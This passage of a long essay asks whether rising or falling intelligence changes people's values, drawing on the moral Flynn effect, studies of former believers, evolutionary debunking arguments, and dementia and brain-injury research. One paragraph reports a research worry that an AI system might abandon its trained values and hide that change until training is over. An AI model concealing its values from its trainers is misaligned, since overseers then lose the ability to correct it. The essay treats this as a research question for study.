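During the twentieth century, test scores and conduct often moved in different directions. The American homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, while scores kept rising. In Norway, conscripts' average scores had been falling for years before the country introduced same-sex marriage in 2009. The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it seems, because older Norwegians passed the law and the conscripts still scored far above their great-grandfathers. Anti-immigration movements also became influential in all five countries that Cavaille and Marshall studied, while people there were spending longer in school. Cavaille and Marshall think the movements would have grown more without the extra schooling, which is plausible given their results.

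The hardest cases for the theory are those in which adults changed their minds quickly. According to Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 40 percent in 2009 to 60 percent in 2015. Many adults must have changed their minds, because younger people replacing older ones could not have raised support that much. In six years, about 6 of every 100 American adults die and about 11 people turn 18. Even if everyone who died had been opposed and everyone who turned 18 was in favour, support would have reached only (40 + 11)/(100 − 6 + 11), or 49 percent. There is no reason to think that the adults who changed their minds had become better at reasoning since 2009. Attitudes to domestic violence also changed a great deal within adult lifetimes. Big Think reports that American men in 1994 approved of it less than American women had in 1968, and many of those men had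 already been adults in 1968.

Even over longer periods, the rise in IQ scores looks too small to explain the change in moral attitudes. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94 percent did in 2021, a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations on a bell curve. At three points per decade, IQ scores would have risen 19 points over those 63 years, or 1.26 standard deviations. The strongest correlation between intelligence and a social attitude in the meta-analyses described earlier was .30, for authoritarianism. If that correlation were wholly causal and also applied to attitudes to interracial marriage, the IQ gain would have shifted those attitudes by 1.26 × .30, or 0.38 standard deviations, which would have raised approval from 4 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

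### What defenders can reply

The true contribution of better reasoning could be well above the calculated 0.38 standard deviations, because correlations between individuals of the same generation can't capture what Flynn called a social multiplier. When he was young, nobody on his basketball team thought of shooting with either hand. Once a few players learned to do it, everyone else had to learn too, and the whole game improved. Something similar could happen with moral arguments. Flynn recalls that congressmen debating votes for women put on record that their wives didn't want the vote and that this settled the matter. A politician who said that today would embarrass himself, because listeners now expect a reason that applies to women other than his wife. No one has measured how large the multiplier is for moral attitudes.

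Defenders can also say that people don't need to become more intelligent to accept a good argument. Pinker says in *Enlightenment Wars* that people first singled out slavery, racism and genocide as evils to eliminate during the Enlightenment, and he gives much of the credit to the ideas of that period in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*. A few philosophers worked out the arguments, and pamphlets, novels and speeches spread them. This explains the timing of abolition well, but it makes the Flynn effect much less important, because on this account values changed when people heard new arguments, whether or not their ability had risen.

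The most promising reply combines the two. Perhaps people need a certain amount of practice with hypotheticals before an argument can persuade them, and after that a well-made argument can change their attitudes within a few years. A small fall in scores, like Norway's, would then do little harm. If this is right, people who are bad at abstract reasoning should have been much slower to accept same-sex marriage, even when they heard the same arguments and knew as many gay people. A survey could test this by measuring all of these things in the same adults over time.

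Pinker was cautious, saying only that the idea of a "moral Flynn effect" was "not crazy". Michael Shermer goes further in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, saying that better abstract reasoning led to better moral reasoning, particularly about other people. The evidence fits Pinker's caution better. Rising ability may well have helped, but it was probably a minor cause of most of these changes.

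### Improvement or drift?

Most people alive today would call the decline of racism an improvement, but they are judging it by the values that the change produced. IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who complains that Pinker uses his book to congratulate educated, cosmopolitan Western liberals on being what they are. If the opposite values had prevailed, the people who held them would probably have written a similar book.

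A fairer test of a moral change is what earlier generations would have said about it, and the answer depends on the change. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in New York State that by allowing slavery the country violated the Declaration of Independence it celebrated. His listeners already believed in liberty, and he asked them to apply that belief consistently. Many slaveholders would still have rejected his conclusion, but they would have had to give up a principle they claimed to hold or insist, falsely, that black people were not fully human. Such changes have a good claim to be improvements even by the standards of the time.

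The loss of religion is different. A devout Canadian mother in 1940 might have welcomed a law that kept her son in school, because she wanted him to get a better job. If she had known that the extra year would make him less likely to belong to any church, she might have thought the harm far outweighed the benefit. He may have had good reasons for leaving, but she would have regarded the result as drift.

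The mother's own values, however, may not have changed. Values often differ between generations because parents failed to pass them on, and the son may never have firmly held his mother's faith. Americans who came to support same-sex marriage as adults did change their minds, but without any known gain in intelligence. Neither case shows an adult with settled values becoming much more intelligent and then abandoning those values.

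## People who lose a religious faith

A gain in intelligence could also change people's values indirectly, by changing what they believe exists (an ontology shift). Suppose a man rests on the Sabbath because he believes God commanded it. If he reads a lot of history and philosophy and concludes that there is no God, he loses his reason for resting then, even though he would still obey God if he thought there was one.

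*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the problem for machines. A machine might have a goal that depends on temperature. When it learns that temperature comes from the movement of atoms, its goal becomes about atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its new picture of the world may not include them at all. Its designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same whatever physics turns out to be true. People and other animals partly work this way, since hunger is unpleasant under any theory of matter.

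In an online debate about whether an AI system would keep its goals as it learned more, one participant argued that people do this easily, since physics students don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that it depends on the ontology shift (the change in someone's basic picture of what exists), and that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful, perfectly good creator can certainly change people's goals. On this view, a more intelligent agent will go through more of these shifts, and some will change what it wants.

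Both could be right. Hardly anything students want depends on whether particles have definite positions, so the stability of their values doesn't show what would happen if they lost a belief that their values did depend on. A devout person who stops believing in God loses such a belief, because she thought God's will gave some of her values their authority. This is probably the hardest test of this kind that many people go through.

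### Which values depend on God?

In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks which values survive a change in the concepts someone uses to understand the world, and he worries that not many do. Evolution gave people innate drives that roughly tracked success in passing on genes. People learn rules of thumb for satisfying those drives, and come to value some of the rules for their own sake. But rules of thumb tend to rely on messy concepts, which are hard to keep caring about once one understands them. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn that every action with an uncertain outcome is a kind of bet. Ngo thinks faith in God is similarly hard to keep as a value after one stops believing that God exists.

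One reader objected that buying groceries is not betting in the sense that people disapprove of, since it carries little risk. Another, Thane Ruthenis, argued that real values survive any ontology shift. He gave the example of a boy who looks forward to a cake that his mother turns out to have been too busy to bake. The boy still likes cake, but the world contains less of what he wants. Similarly, a former believer would still value a being like God if there were one, and in the meantime can look for other things to care about.

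The obvious reply is that the boy's liking for cake never depended on that particular cake, while many believers think God is what *makes* other things good. If a woman values chastity only because God commands it, she has no reason to value it once she stops believing. Ruthenis answered that such values were only means to doing God's will. He also suggested that values might be defined as whatever survives an ontology shift, but that definition would make his claim true no matter what happened to former believers.

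Another participant said that a truly committed believer can't imagine being an unbeliever and wouldn't accept her later, unbelieving self as a legitimate successor. Losing her faith would therefore be value drift by her earlier self's standard, however content she was afterwards. Ruthenis thought this showed only that religions encourage their members to think this way.

Two people who start with similar values and learn the same thing may still end up disagreeing. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), which lists the change from theism to atheism among the big ontology shifts, gives a hypothetical example of two people who oppose coercion. Both come to see the mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on each other. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other also stops using guilt to force himself to do things. Their values move further apart as their understanding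 improves, contrary to what rationalists expect.

To test Ruthenis's view fairly, we should say in advance which values depend on God. Respect for religious tradition and obedience to religious authority should weaken when people stop believing in God. Care for family and friends should be more likely to last, because those people still exist.

### What former believers keep

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) compared people who were religious, people who used to be, and people who never had been. "Residue" means the religious habits of thought and conduct that people keep after leaving. Young (2020) describes the paper's three studies in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*. The first surveyed just over 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 percent of whom had left a religion. Participants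 rated their own helpfulness and answered questions about whether they preferred everyone in a group to do well or aimed for individual success. In all three places, religious people gave the most generous answers, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

The second study had 1,626 participants, who could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Former believers gave less than religious people but more than those who had never been religious. Participants could also volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey. Among those who did, religious people offered more time than either other group. Young points out that participants had first answered questions about religion, which may have reminded believers and former believers of their duty to be charitable. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because participants answered many other questions too.

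The third study used annual surveys of New Zealanders between 2009 and 2017. In any year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop volunteering. But volunteers who never had a religion may also tend to continue. A more useful comparison would be between volunteers who leave their religion and those who keep it. If both groups stop volunteering at the same low rate, losing faith probably has little effect on whether people volunteer.

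Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, measured all ten of Schwartz's values in three groups in Belgium: 126 believers who had a religious education growing up, 123 people who had one but no longer believed in God, and 123 unbelievers who never had one. The last column below shows where the former believers' average falls between the averages of the other two groups, where 0 percent matches the people who were never religious and 100 percent matches the believers.

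| | Believers | Former believers | Never religious | Position of former believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Hedonism | 4.31 | 4.61 | 4.87 | 46% |
| Security | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 51% |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 58% |
| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 | 121% |
| Average age | 40.3 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 46% |

The results broadly fit the prediction. Former believers valued tradition hardly more than people who had never been religious, though this is partly true by definition, because Schwartz counts respect for religious customs as part of tradition. The groups differed little in benevolence and even less in universalism. *The amoral atheist?* likewise found that religious people put more weight on moral concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and authority, but that unbelievers were no more amoral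 than believers.

The values near the middle of the table are harder to interpret because the former believers were also about halfway between the other groups in age. After Saroglou and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, a religious upbringing still predicted slightly higher benevolence, but it no longer clearly predicted lower hedonism or a weaker interest in power. Without that adjustment, the gap in benevolence between former believers and people who were never religious is 0.11 points on a six-point scale. The 95 percent range for that gap is about −0.07 to 0.29, so the 58 percent in the table is very imprecise.

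The former believers and the believers had similar overall priorities. Both groups ranked benevolence, universalism, self-direction, hedonism and security as their top five, in slightly different orders, and put power last. But people who had never been religious had the same top five. A former believer may therefore resemble a believer because both resemble most other Belgians, not because her religious values survived.

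*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) used surveys that followed adolescents in the United States for 10 to 11 years, into their mid-to-late twenties. Schwadel and Hardy describe the results in *Faith still shapes morals and values* (The Conversation). People who had left religion fell between the consistently religious and the consistently nonreligious in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition. They were not significantly more benevolent than the nonreligious. This is nearly the opposite of the Belgian result, in which people raised religious seemed to keep some benevolence but little attachment to tradition. Religion's lasting influence was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, so the kind of religion people leave may explain some of the difference.

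Schwadel and Hardy also found that the residue can fade. People who had left religion longer ago were more like those who had never been religious. A survey taken soon after people leave would therefore overstate how much of their religious values they keep in the long run.

Some experiments with money found no lasting effect of a religious upbringing. In *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, 766 Spaniards played games in which they could share money with others. Non-religious players gave less than religious ones. But two groups of non-religious players, who seem to have differed in whether they were raised religious, behaved alike. Only about 230 of the participants had no religion, so the study could have missed a small difference.

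### Before and after leaving

Comparing believers with former believers can't show whether leaving changed anyone, because those who left may already have been different. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, during which 188 left their faith. Just over 82 percent of the leavers became non-believers, and some of the others joined another religion (Jarrett, 2018, *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*).

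The values of people who left their religion changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed. Stimulation was the only value that rose more among leavers. But at the start, those who would later leave already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about self-direction, hedonism and power. Much of the gap between believers and former believers therefore probably exists before anyone leaves.

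This complicates the idea that people lose a belief first and their values change afterward. A student who dislikes being told what to do may find it easier to doubt a God who gives orders. Hui and colleagues suggest that beliefs and values may start to change long before people leave their faith. The study may also have ended too early to detect slow changes, since some participants had probably left only a few months before the last survey.

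Becoming religious seems to change values more clearly. *In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) found that several of 46 converts' values changed over three years, but their personalities did not. *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities* (Chan, Lau and colleagues) followed 695 Chinese Christians and non-believers for about three years. Being Christian predicted valuing tradition more over time, and self-direction, hedonism and security less. These changes may come from sermons and religious friends as much as from belief in God. If so, a former believer who still goes to church might keep some values that she would lose if she stopped attending.

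None of these studies shows that people left because they had become better at reasoning. The leavers in Hong Kong and elsewhere came to believe more strongly than those who stayed that fate governs events, though people can influence it. That would be surprising if most of them had reasoned their way to a scientific view of the world. Some people surely lose their faith through argument, and their values might change differently.

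Believers can also protect their values by protecting their beliefs. A man who avoids sceptical books is defending his goals much as Omohundro predicts, but he does it by refusing to learn. This should become harder as he becomes more intelligent, because he will think of some of the books' objections himself.

### Learning where a moral belief came from

People can also come to doubt a value when they learn why they hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it either way.

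Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. They claim that it shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right, and that values shaped this way are unjustified. Some apply this reasoning only to particular values. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, for example, argue that it undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Others, including Joyce and Sharon Street, apply it to moral values in general.

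Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Critics say the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up nearly all of one's moral beliefs because of it. If moral truths depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes may matter much less. Dale and Saad doubt that this removes the problem entirely.

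Dale and Saad worry that an AI system could adopt good values in training and then change them after encountering a debunking argument. Training it to accept only some of these arguments might not be enough. A system that learned to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Another danger is that an AI could hide its response to such arguments until its training is over. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a child in a strict religious home who sets her doubts aside until she can explore them freely.

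A person can accept that a value is unjustified and still act on it. A father who learns that he evolved to love his children because they carry his genes doesn't usually love them any less. Humeans explain this by saying that his love never depended on a belief that his children matter more than others. Debunking should have more effect on someone who holds a value because she thinks it is true. A judge who believes that criminals deserve to suffer might give shorter sentences if she came to see that belief as a leftover instinct for revenge.

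Dale and Saad's argument is about what people and machines *should* conclude, not how often people change their conduct. Millions of students have learned evolutionary explanations of kindness and revenge without any obvious change in how they treat others. Some people start giving to distant strangers, or stop eating meat, after reading moral philosophy, but they usually encounter many other arguments at the same time. Researchers could teach a debunking argument to randomly chosen students and check months later whether they gave more to strangers than other students did. They could also check whether the most intelligent students changed most, since those students should find it easier both to follow the argument and to think of reasons to ignore it.

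## Dementia and brain injury

Dementia reduces the mental ability of adults whose values have had decades to settle. If those values depended on general intelligence, they should fade as it declines, whichever disease is responsible. Alzheimer's disease and behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) are a good test of this because they damage different parts of the brain.

Alzheimer's usually starts with forgetting recent events. The damage begins in and around the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, and spreads towards the back of the brain. In behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), the first sign is often a change in how someone treats other people. A considerate man may start insulting guests, or take no notice when his wife cries, while still remembering their weekend plans. The disease damages the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes.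 The damage often includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that people need to evaluate emotional and social situations.

In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with bvFTD and 7 people with Alzheimer's. They concluded that changes in moral judgment depend more on which brain networks a disease damages than on how far overall mental ability has declined.

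| Disease | What declines first | Moral judgment and feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Memory, then abstract reasoning | Patients mostly still recoil from harming people, but reason less well about moral problems |
| bvFTD | Social conduct and emotion, often with planning | Patients show less empathy and guilt, and misjudge the importance of intentions |
| Parkinson's | Movement, sometimes with planning | 19 patients chose much as healthy people did |
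| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Control of the muscles | Largely normal, unless the disease also affects the frontal and temporal lobes |

The comparison between Alzheimer's and bvFTD is the most informative, since the review found only one study each of Parkinson's and ALS.

### Dilemmas and intentions

Many of these studies used the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the impersonal version, you can pull a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the personal version, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but wouldn't push the man. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian choice, because utilitarians believe the right act is the one that does the most good. But people might push him because they care equally about all six people, or because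 they aren't bothered by killing a man.

In 2005, Mendez and colleagues compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew the moral rules and could judge impersonal dilemmas. The patients with frontotemporal dementia had trouble only with the quick, emotional judgments that personal dilemmas call for. Fong and colleagues (2017) measured bodily arousal in small groups of healthy people, people with Alzheimer's and people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) as they considered a personal and an impersonal dilemma. The first two groups became more aroused, and felt more conflict, over the personal dilemma. People with bvFTD reacted less and were more willing to do harm in the personal dilemma.

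Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues (2021) measured feelings separately from choices in 26 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). The patients made normal choices, but 16 of them said they felt "extremely good" after deciding the most difficult dilemmas. A test that recorded only choices would have missed this. Capitani and colleagues write that people with bvFTD consistently lean towards utilitarian choices, but this study is an exception, and unusual feelings about harm may be a more reliable sign of the disease than utilitarian choices.

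Even a utilitarian choice may not reflect a change in values. Gleichgerrcht and colleagues asked 22 people with bvFTD about the footbridge dilemma. The 13 who would push the man were worse than the other 9 at judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes, but the two groups had similar empathy scores and knew the moral rules equally well. Perhaps those who would push the man cared about him but failed to imagine his terror.

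Another kind of test separates what a person intends from what happens. Suppose a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee.

| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| **She thinks it is sugar** | No harm | Accidental harm |
| **She thinks it is poison** | Attempted harm | Deliberate harm |

Healthy adults usually blame a person more for attempted harm than for accidental harm. Baez and colleagues (2014) tested these judgments in 19 people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) and 8 people with injuries limited to the frontal lobes. Both groups judged attempted harm to be more acceptable than healthy people did. The patients with bvFTD were also less willing to excuse accidents.

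This pattern could come from a failure of reasoning. To judge the woman fairly, a patient has to remember what she believed and weigh it against what happened. If he can't do both, he may judge her by the outcome, however much he cares about her friend. Some of the studies in the review link poor understanding of intentions to poor executive function, the ability to plan, hold things in mind and suppress distractions. Loss of concern for others is harder to explain this way. In a study of 37 people with bvFTD, neither executive function nor the ability to read other people accounted for it. So the disease probably weakens concern itself, at least in part.

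Alzheimer's seems to do more damage to moral reasoning. Torralva and colleagues gave Kohlberg's moral interview to 25 people with Alzheimer's, who did much worse than healthy people. Those with the weakest abstract reasoning tended to have the lowest scores. But the interview is about justifications, so someone who would still never steal may do badly because she can no longer explain why stealing is wrong.

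Most of these studies were small, and few controlled properly for how advanced each patient's disease was. Capitani and colleagues also left out studies that dealt only with cheating or dishonesty. Their review is therefore better evidence of how patients judge imaginary cases than of how they behave.

### What people with bvFTD say they value

Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, question whether utilitarian choices in bvFTD come from coldness. They interviewed seven people with mild bvFTD and seven healthy older people about seven dilemmas. Only two dilemmas asked whether to violate one person's rights to help others. The rest asked whether to sacrifice one's own interests for strangers, or to treat a family member no better than anyone else. Giving away money you could have kept is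 also a utilitarian choice, but few people would call it callous.

The patients and the healthy people had nearly the same average scores, 15.1 and 15.7 on a scale from 7 to 28, where lower scores are more utilitarian. But each group had seven people, and the 95 percent range for the difference runs from the patients being about 4 points more utilitarian to 3 points less, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

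The groups differed more in how they talked. Patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. One patient said that turning down money so that it could go towards curing HIV gave "a good feeling inside". When asked what they tried to live by, three patients and one healthy person spoke of kindness or love. Five of the seven patients said they wouldn't break a rule to achieve a goal, whereas six of the seven healthy people said they might.

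Antoniou and colleagues conclude that people with mild behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia still have prosocial values. The interviews are some evidence for this, but a person can still state a value after he has stopped caring about it. The patients often couldn't explain their answers, even when pressed. They also broke the rules of the dilemmas more often than healthy people, despite saying that people should obey rules. One patient wanted to split a dose of medicine between two children, though under the dilemma's rules half a dose wouldn't work. The researchers did not observe how patients behaved at home.

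The disease may leave someone sincerely believing in kindness but unable to notice when others need it. Or he may repeat what he used to believe without feeling anything. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by telling patients that someone nearby is upset. A patient who still values kindness should try to help once he knows, while one who only repeats his old beliefs would have no reason to.

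### What relatives notice

Families see far more of a patient's behavior than an interviewer does. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had ALS, which served as a comparison because it mainly affects movement. The table gives the average answers.

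| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
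| How much does the illness impair daily life? (higher = more) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

All three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so the severity of disability doesn't explain why relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in identity. The difference from Alzheimer's was modest. If we paired relatives from the two groups at random, the relative of the person with frontotemporal dementia would report the greater change in about 62 of 100 pairs.

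Relatives also rated how much the patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and in 15 other traits, such as curiosity and humour. They reported symptoms too, such as memory loss and depression. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how well each kind of change predicted perceived identity change, with the others held constant. A coefficient of .50 means an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with an increase of half a standard deviation in perceived identity change.

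| Predictor | All patients | Frontotemporal dementia only | Alzheimer's only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral change | .73 | .80 | .52 |
| Memory loss | −.03 | −.10 | .28 |

Moral change was by far the best predictor overall. Language problems had a small effect (.15), and changes in non-moral traits had no detectable effect. Strohminger and Nichols say that memory loss had no measurable effect either, but that is less certain for Alzheimer's. The table's estimate for that group is .28, and the published significance level implies a 95 percent range of roughly −.05 to .61, so memory loss could matter a good deal to the families of Alzheimer's patients.

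Lewis and Riley (*Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship*, 2021) report a similar pattern among 35 people caring for a husband or wife with dementia. Those whose partners behaved disruptively, or needed more help with everyday tasks, were more likely to feel they had lost their earlier relationship. Memory problems did not clearly predict this feeling, but the memory questionnaire was unreliable, and the study was too small to detect any but strong correlations.

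A relative's sense that the patient has become someone else does not measure the patient's values. A man who no longer starts conversations or remembers birthdays may seem unloving when he is only apathetic or forgetful. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed frontotemporal dementia separately, they counted apathy as one of four symptoms of moral change. The same relative also judged both the patient's morals and his identity, so an exhausted wife might answer both sets of questions harshly. People who say "he's not the same person" may also just mean that he has changed a lot. *The moral self and moral duties*, a study of imaginary brain transplants, acknowledges that its design could not fully separate judgments of identity from judgments of similarity.

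The survey suggests that people can lose much of their memory without their families thinking their character has gone. If Alzheimer's regularly destroyed values as it does memories, relatives would probably have noticed.

### Which self should decide?

When an illness changes what someone wants, families and doctors may have to choose between the person's earlier wishes and present ones. The earlier wishes may be written in an advance directive, a set of instructions for future medical care in case the person can no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's whom a medical student had met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what seemed to be random order, and was remarkably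 cheerful. Suppose that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment that would prolong her life with dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do.

Dworkin thinks the doctors should let Margo die. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good meal, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. A woman who wants to be a good mother, and not just to feel like one, would have a worse life by her own standards if she failed without knowing it. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, explains that Dworkin generally considers critical interests more important. Dworkin believes that Margo can no longer form new critical interests, so those she formed earlier still count. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests,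 and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thinks ignoring her directive would be crueller than following it, because it would violate her autonomy and dignity.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that the woman with dementia enjoys her life and does not want to die. People who sign directives may also be wrong about what living with dementia will be like. A more radical objection is that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, notes that this may be true in the late stages of Alzheimer's if psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person over time. He doubts that the thought experiments philosophers use to support such theories tell us much about real patients.

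Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still have critical interests. In her view, valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values helping others thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel ashamed when she lets someone down. Valuing in this sense doesn't require a view of one's life as a whole. A woman with Alzheimer's who can't say which city she lives in might still become upset when nobody lets her help with the dishes, because she doesn't want to be a burden. She would seem to be judging herself by a standard, not just wanting to wash dishes.

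Jaworska also argues that such a patient can keep some autonomy. The woman may need a nurse to work out how she can help, but on this view she still chooses the goal herself. Her intelligence in Bostrom's sense could therefore decline a long way before she lost all her values.

The studies of moral judgment give some support to Jaworska. Most people with Alzheimer's in those studies still disliked harming others, and the disease tends to spare the ventromedial cortex in its early stages. But a person can dislike harming others without thinking that they *ought* to care about it, and patients in the late stages can rarely say enough to show whether they think so. It is also unclear whether Margo valued her painting or only enjoyed it. If she only enjoyed it, Dworkin could be right about her and wrong about many other patients.

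Neither view gives a comfortable answer for bvFTD. Suppose a generous man develops the disease, refuses to give his grandchildren anything, and insists that he is right. If he can still value things, Jaworska's argument gives us a reason to respect what he now says. But the disease made him mean, rather than any reason he accepted, and his earlier self would have been horrified. This is value drift, and there is a strong case for giving more weight to what his earlier self wanted.

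### Injuries that spare intelligence

Dementia eventually damages so much of the brain that its effects on values are hard to separate from its effects on reasoning. Some injuries are more selective. The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman described in Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), *The neurobiology of moral sense*. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar up through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He could soon speak and move normally, but his doctors reported that he had become rude and impatient and kept abandoning his plans. His employers wouldn't take him back. The evidence about Gage is thin, and he later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, so he may have recovered better than the legend suggests.

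In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described a patient called EVR. He was a successful accountant in his mid-thirties, with a wife and children, when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He still scored well above average on IQ tests after the operation, but he went bankrupt after putting his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, lost one job after another, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared the seating, menu and atmosphere of each place without reaching a decision.

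EVR still knew right from wrong. When Saver and Damasio tested him later, he could think of ways to handle social problems and predict the likely consequences. In Kohlberg's interview he reasoned at a level between stages 4 and 5, which few adults exceed. Someone judging his values from that interview could not have told how he was living.

EVR may have kept all his values. His decisions hurt him as much as anyone else, and he presumably still preferred solvency to bankruptcy. Damasio's explanation is that feelings normally mark some options as bad before a person thinks them through. Without those feelings, EVR could list the advantages of every restaurant, but no restaurant stood out. Heylighen similarly argues that an intelligence without built-in preferences would be overwhelmed by options.

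Marazziti and colleagues note that Damasio's group designed new tests for patients with ventromedial damage because these patients scored normally on standard ones. In the best-known test, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large penalties lead to an average net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but lead to an average net gain of $250 over ten. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with smaller payments. Patients with ventromedial damage want to win, but they tend to keep choosing the losing decks, sometimes even after they can say which decks are bad.

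Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested the moral judgments of six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients rejected killing people for selfish reasons, as other people do, and differed mainly when a terrible act would save several lives. In one scenario, enemy soldiers will find and kill everybody who is hiding, including a crying baby, unless someone smothers the baby. The patients were more likely than other people to approve of smothering the baby.

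The patients may have lost the usual horror at killing a baby and so simply counted lives, but an experiment with the ultimatum game makes it harder to see them as purely calculating. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Tranel found that patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though accepting would have left them with more money. The injury seems to make some concerns count for less than before and others for more.

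The patients with bvFTD don't match this pattern exactly. Van den Stock and colleagues found that 13 of them gave more utilitarian answers even to low-conflict personal dilemmas. The disease affects more than the ventromedial cortex, which may be why it changes judgments that the injuries don't.

### Damage in early childhood

EVR had learned to care about other people before his operation. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had suffered damage to the same part of the brain before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. But they stole, lied and were violent. Punishment had little effect on them, and they showed little guilt. Each had a child and neglected it.

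Unlike EVR, these patients also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They mostly justified their answers by saying what would avoid punishment, as children of about ten typically do. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) tested a larger group of people with childhood injuries and people who suffered similar injuries as adults. The researchers asked participants whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule or hurt somebody for personal gain. People with childhood injuries accepted this more often than healthy people did, but people with adult injuries did not.

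| | Injury in adulthood | Injury in childhood |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | Often normal | Normal in the two cases that Anderson and colleagues studied |
| Moral reasoning | Advanced in EVR's case | Like a child's in both cases |
| Harming others for personal gain, in imagined situations | Rejected as often as by healthy people | Accepted more often |
| Conduct | Poor decisions, often at the patient's own expense | Theft, lying and violence in both cases |

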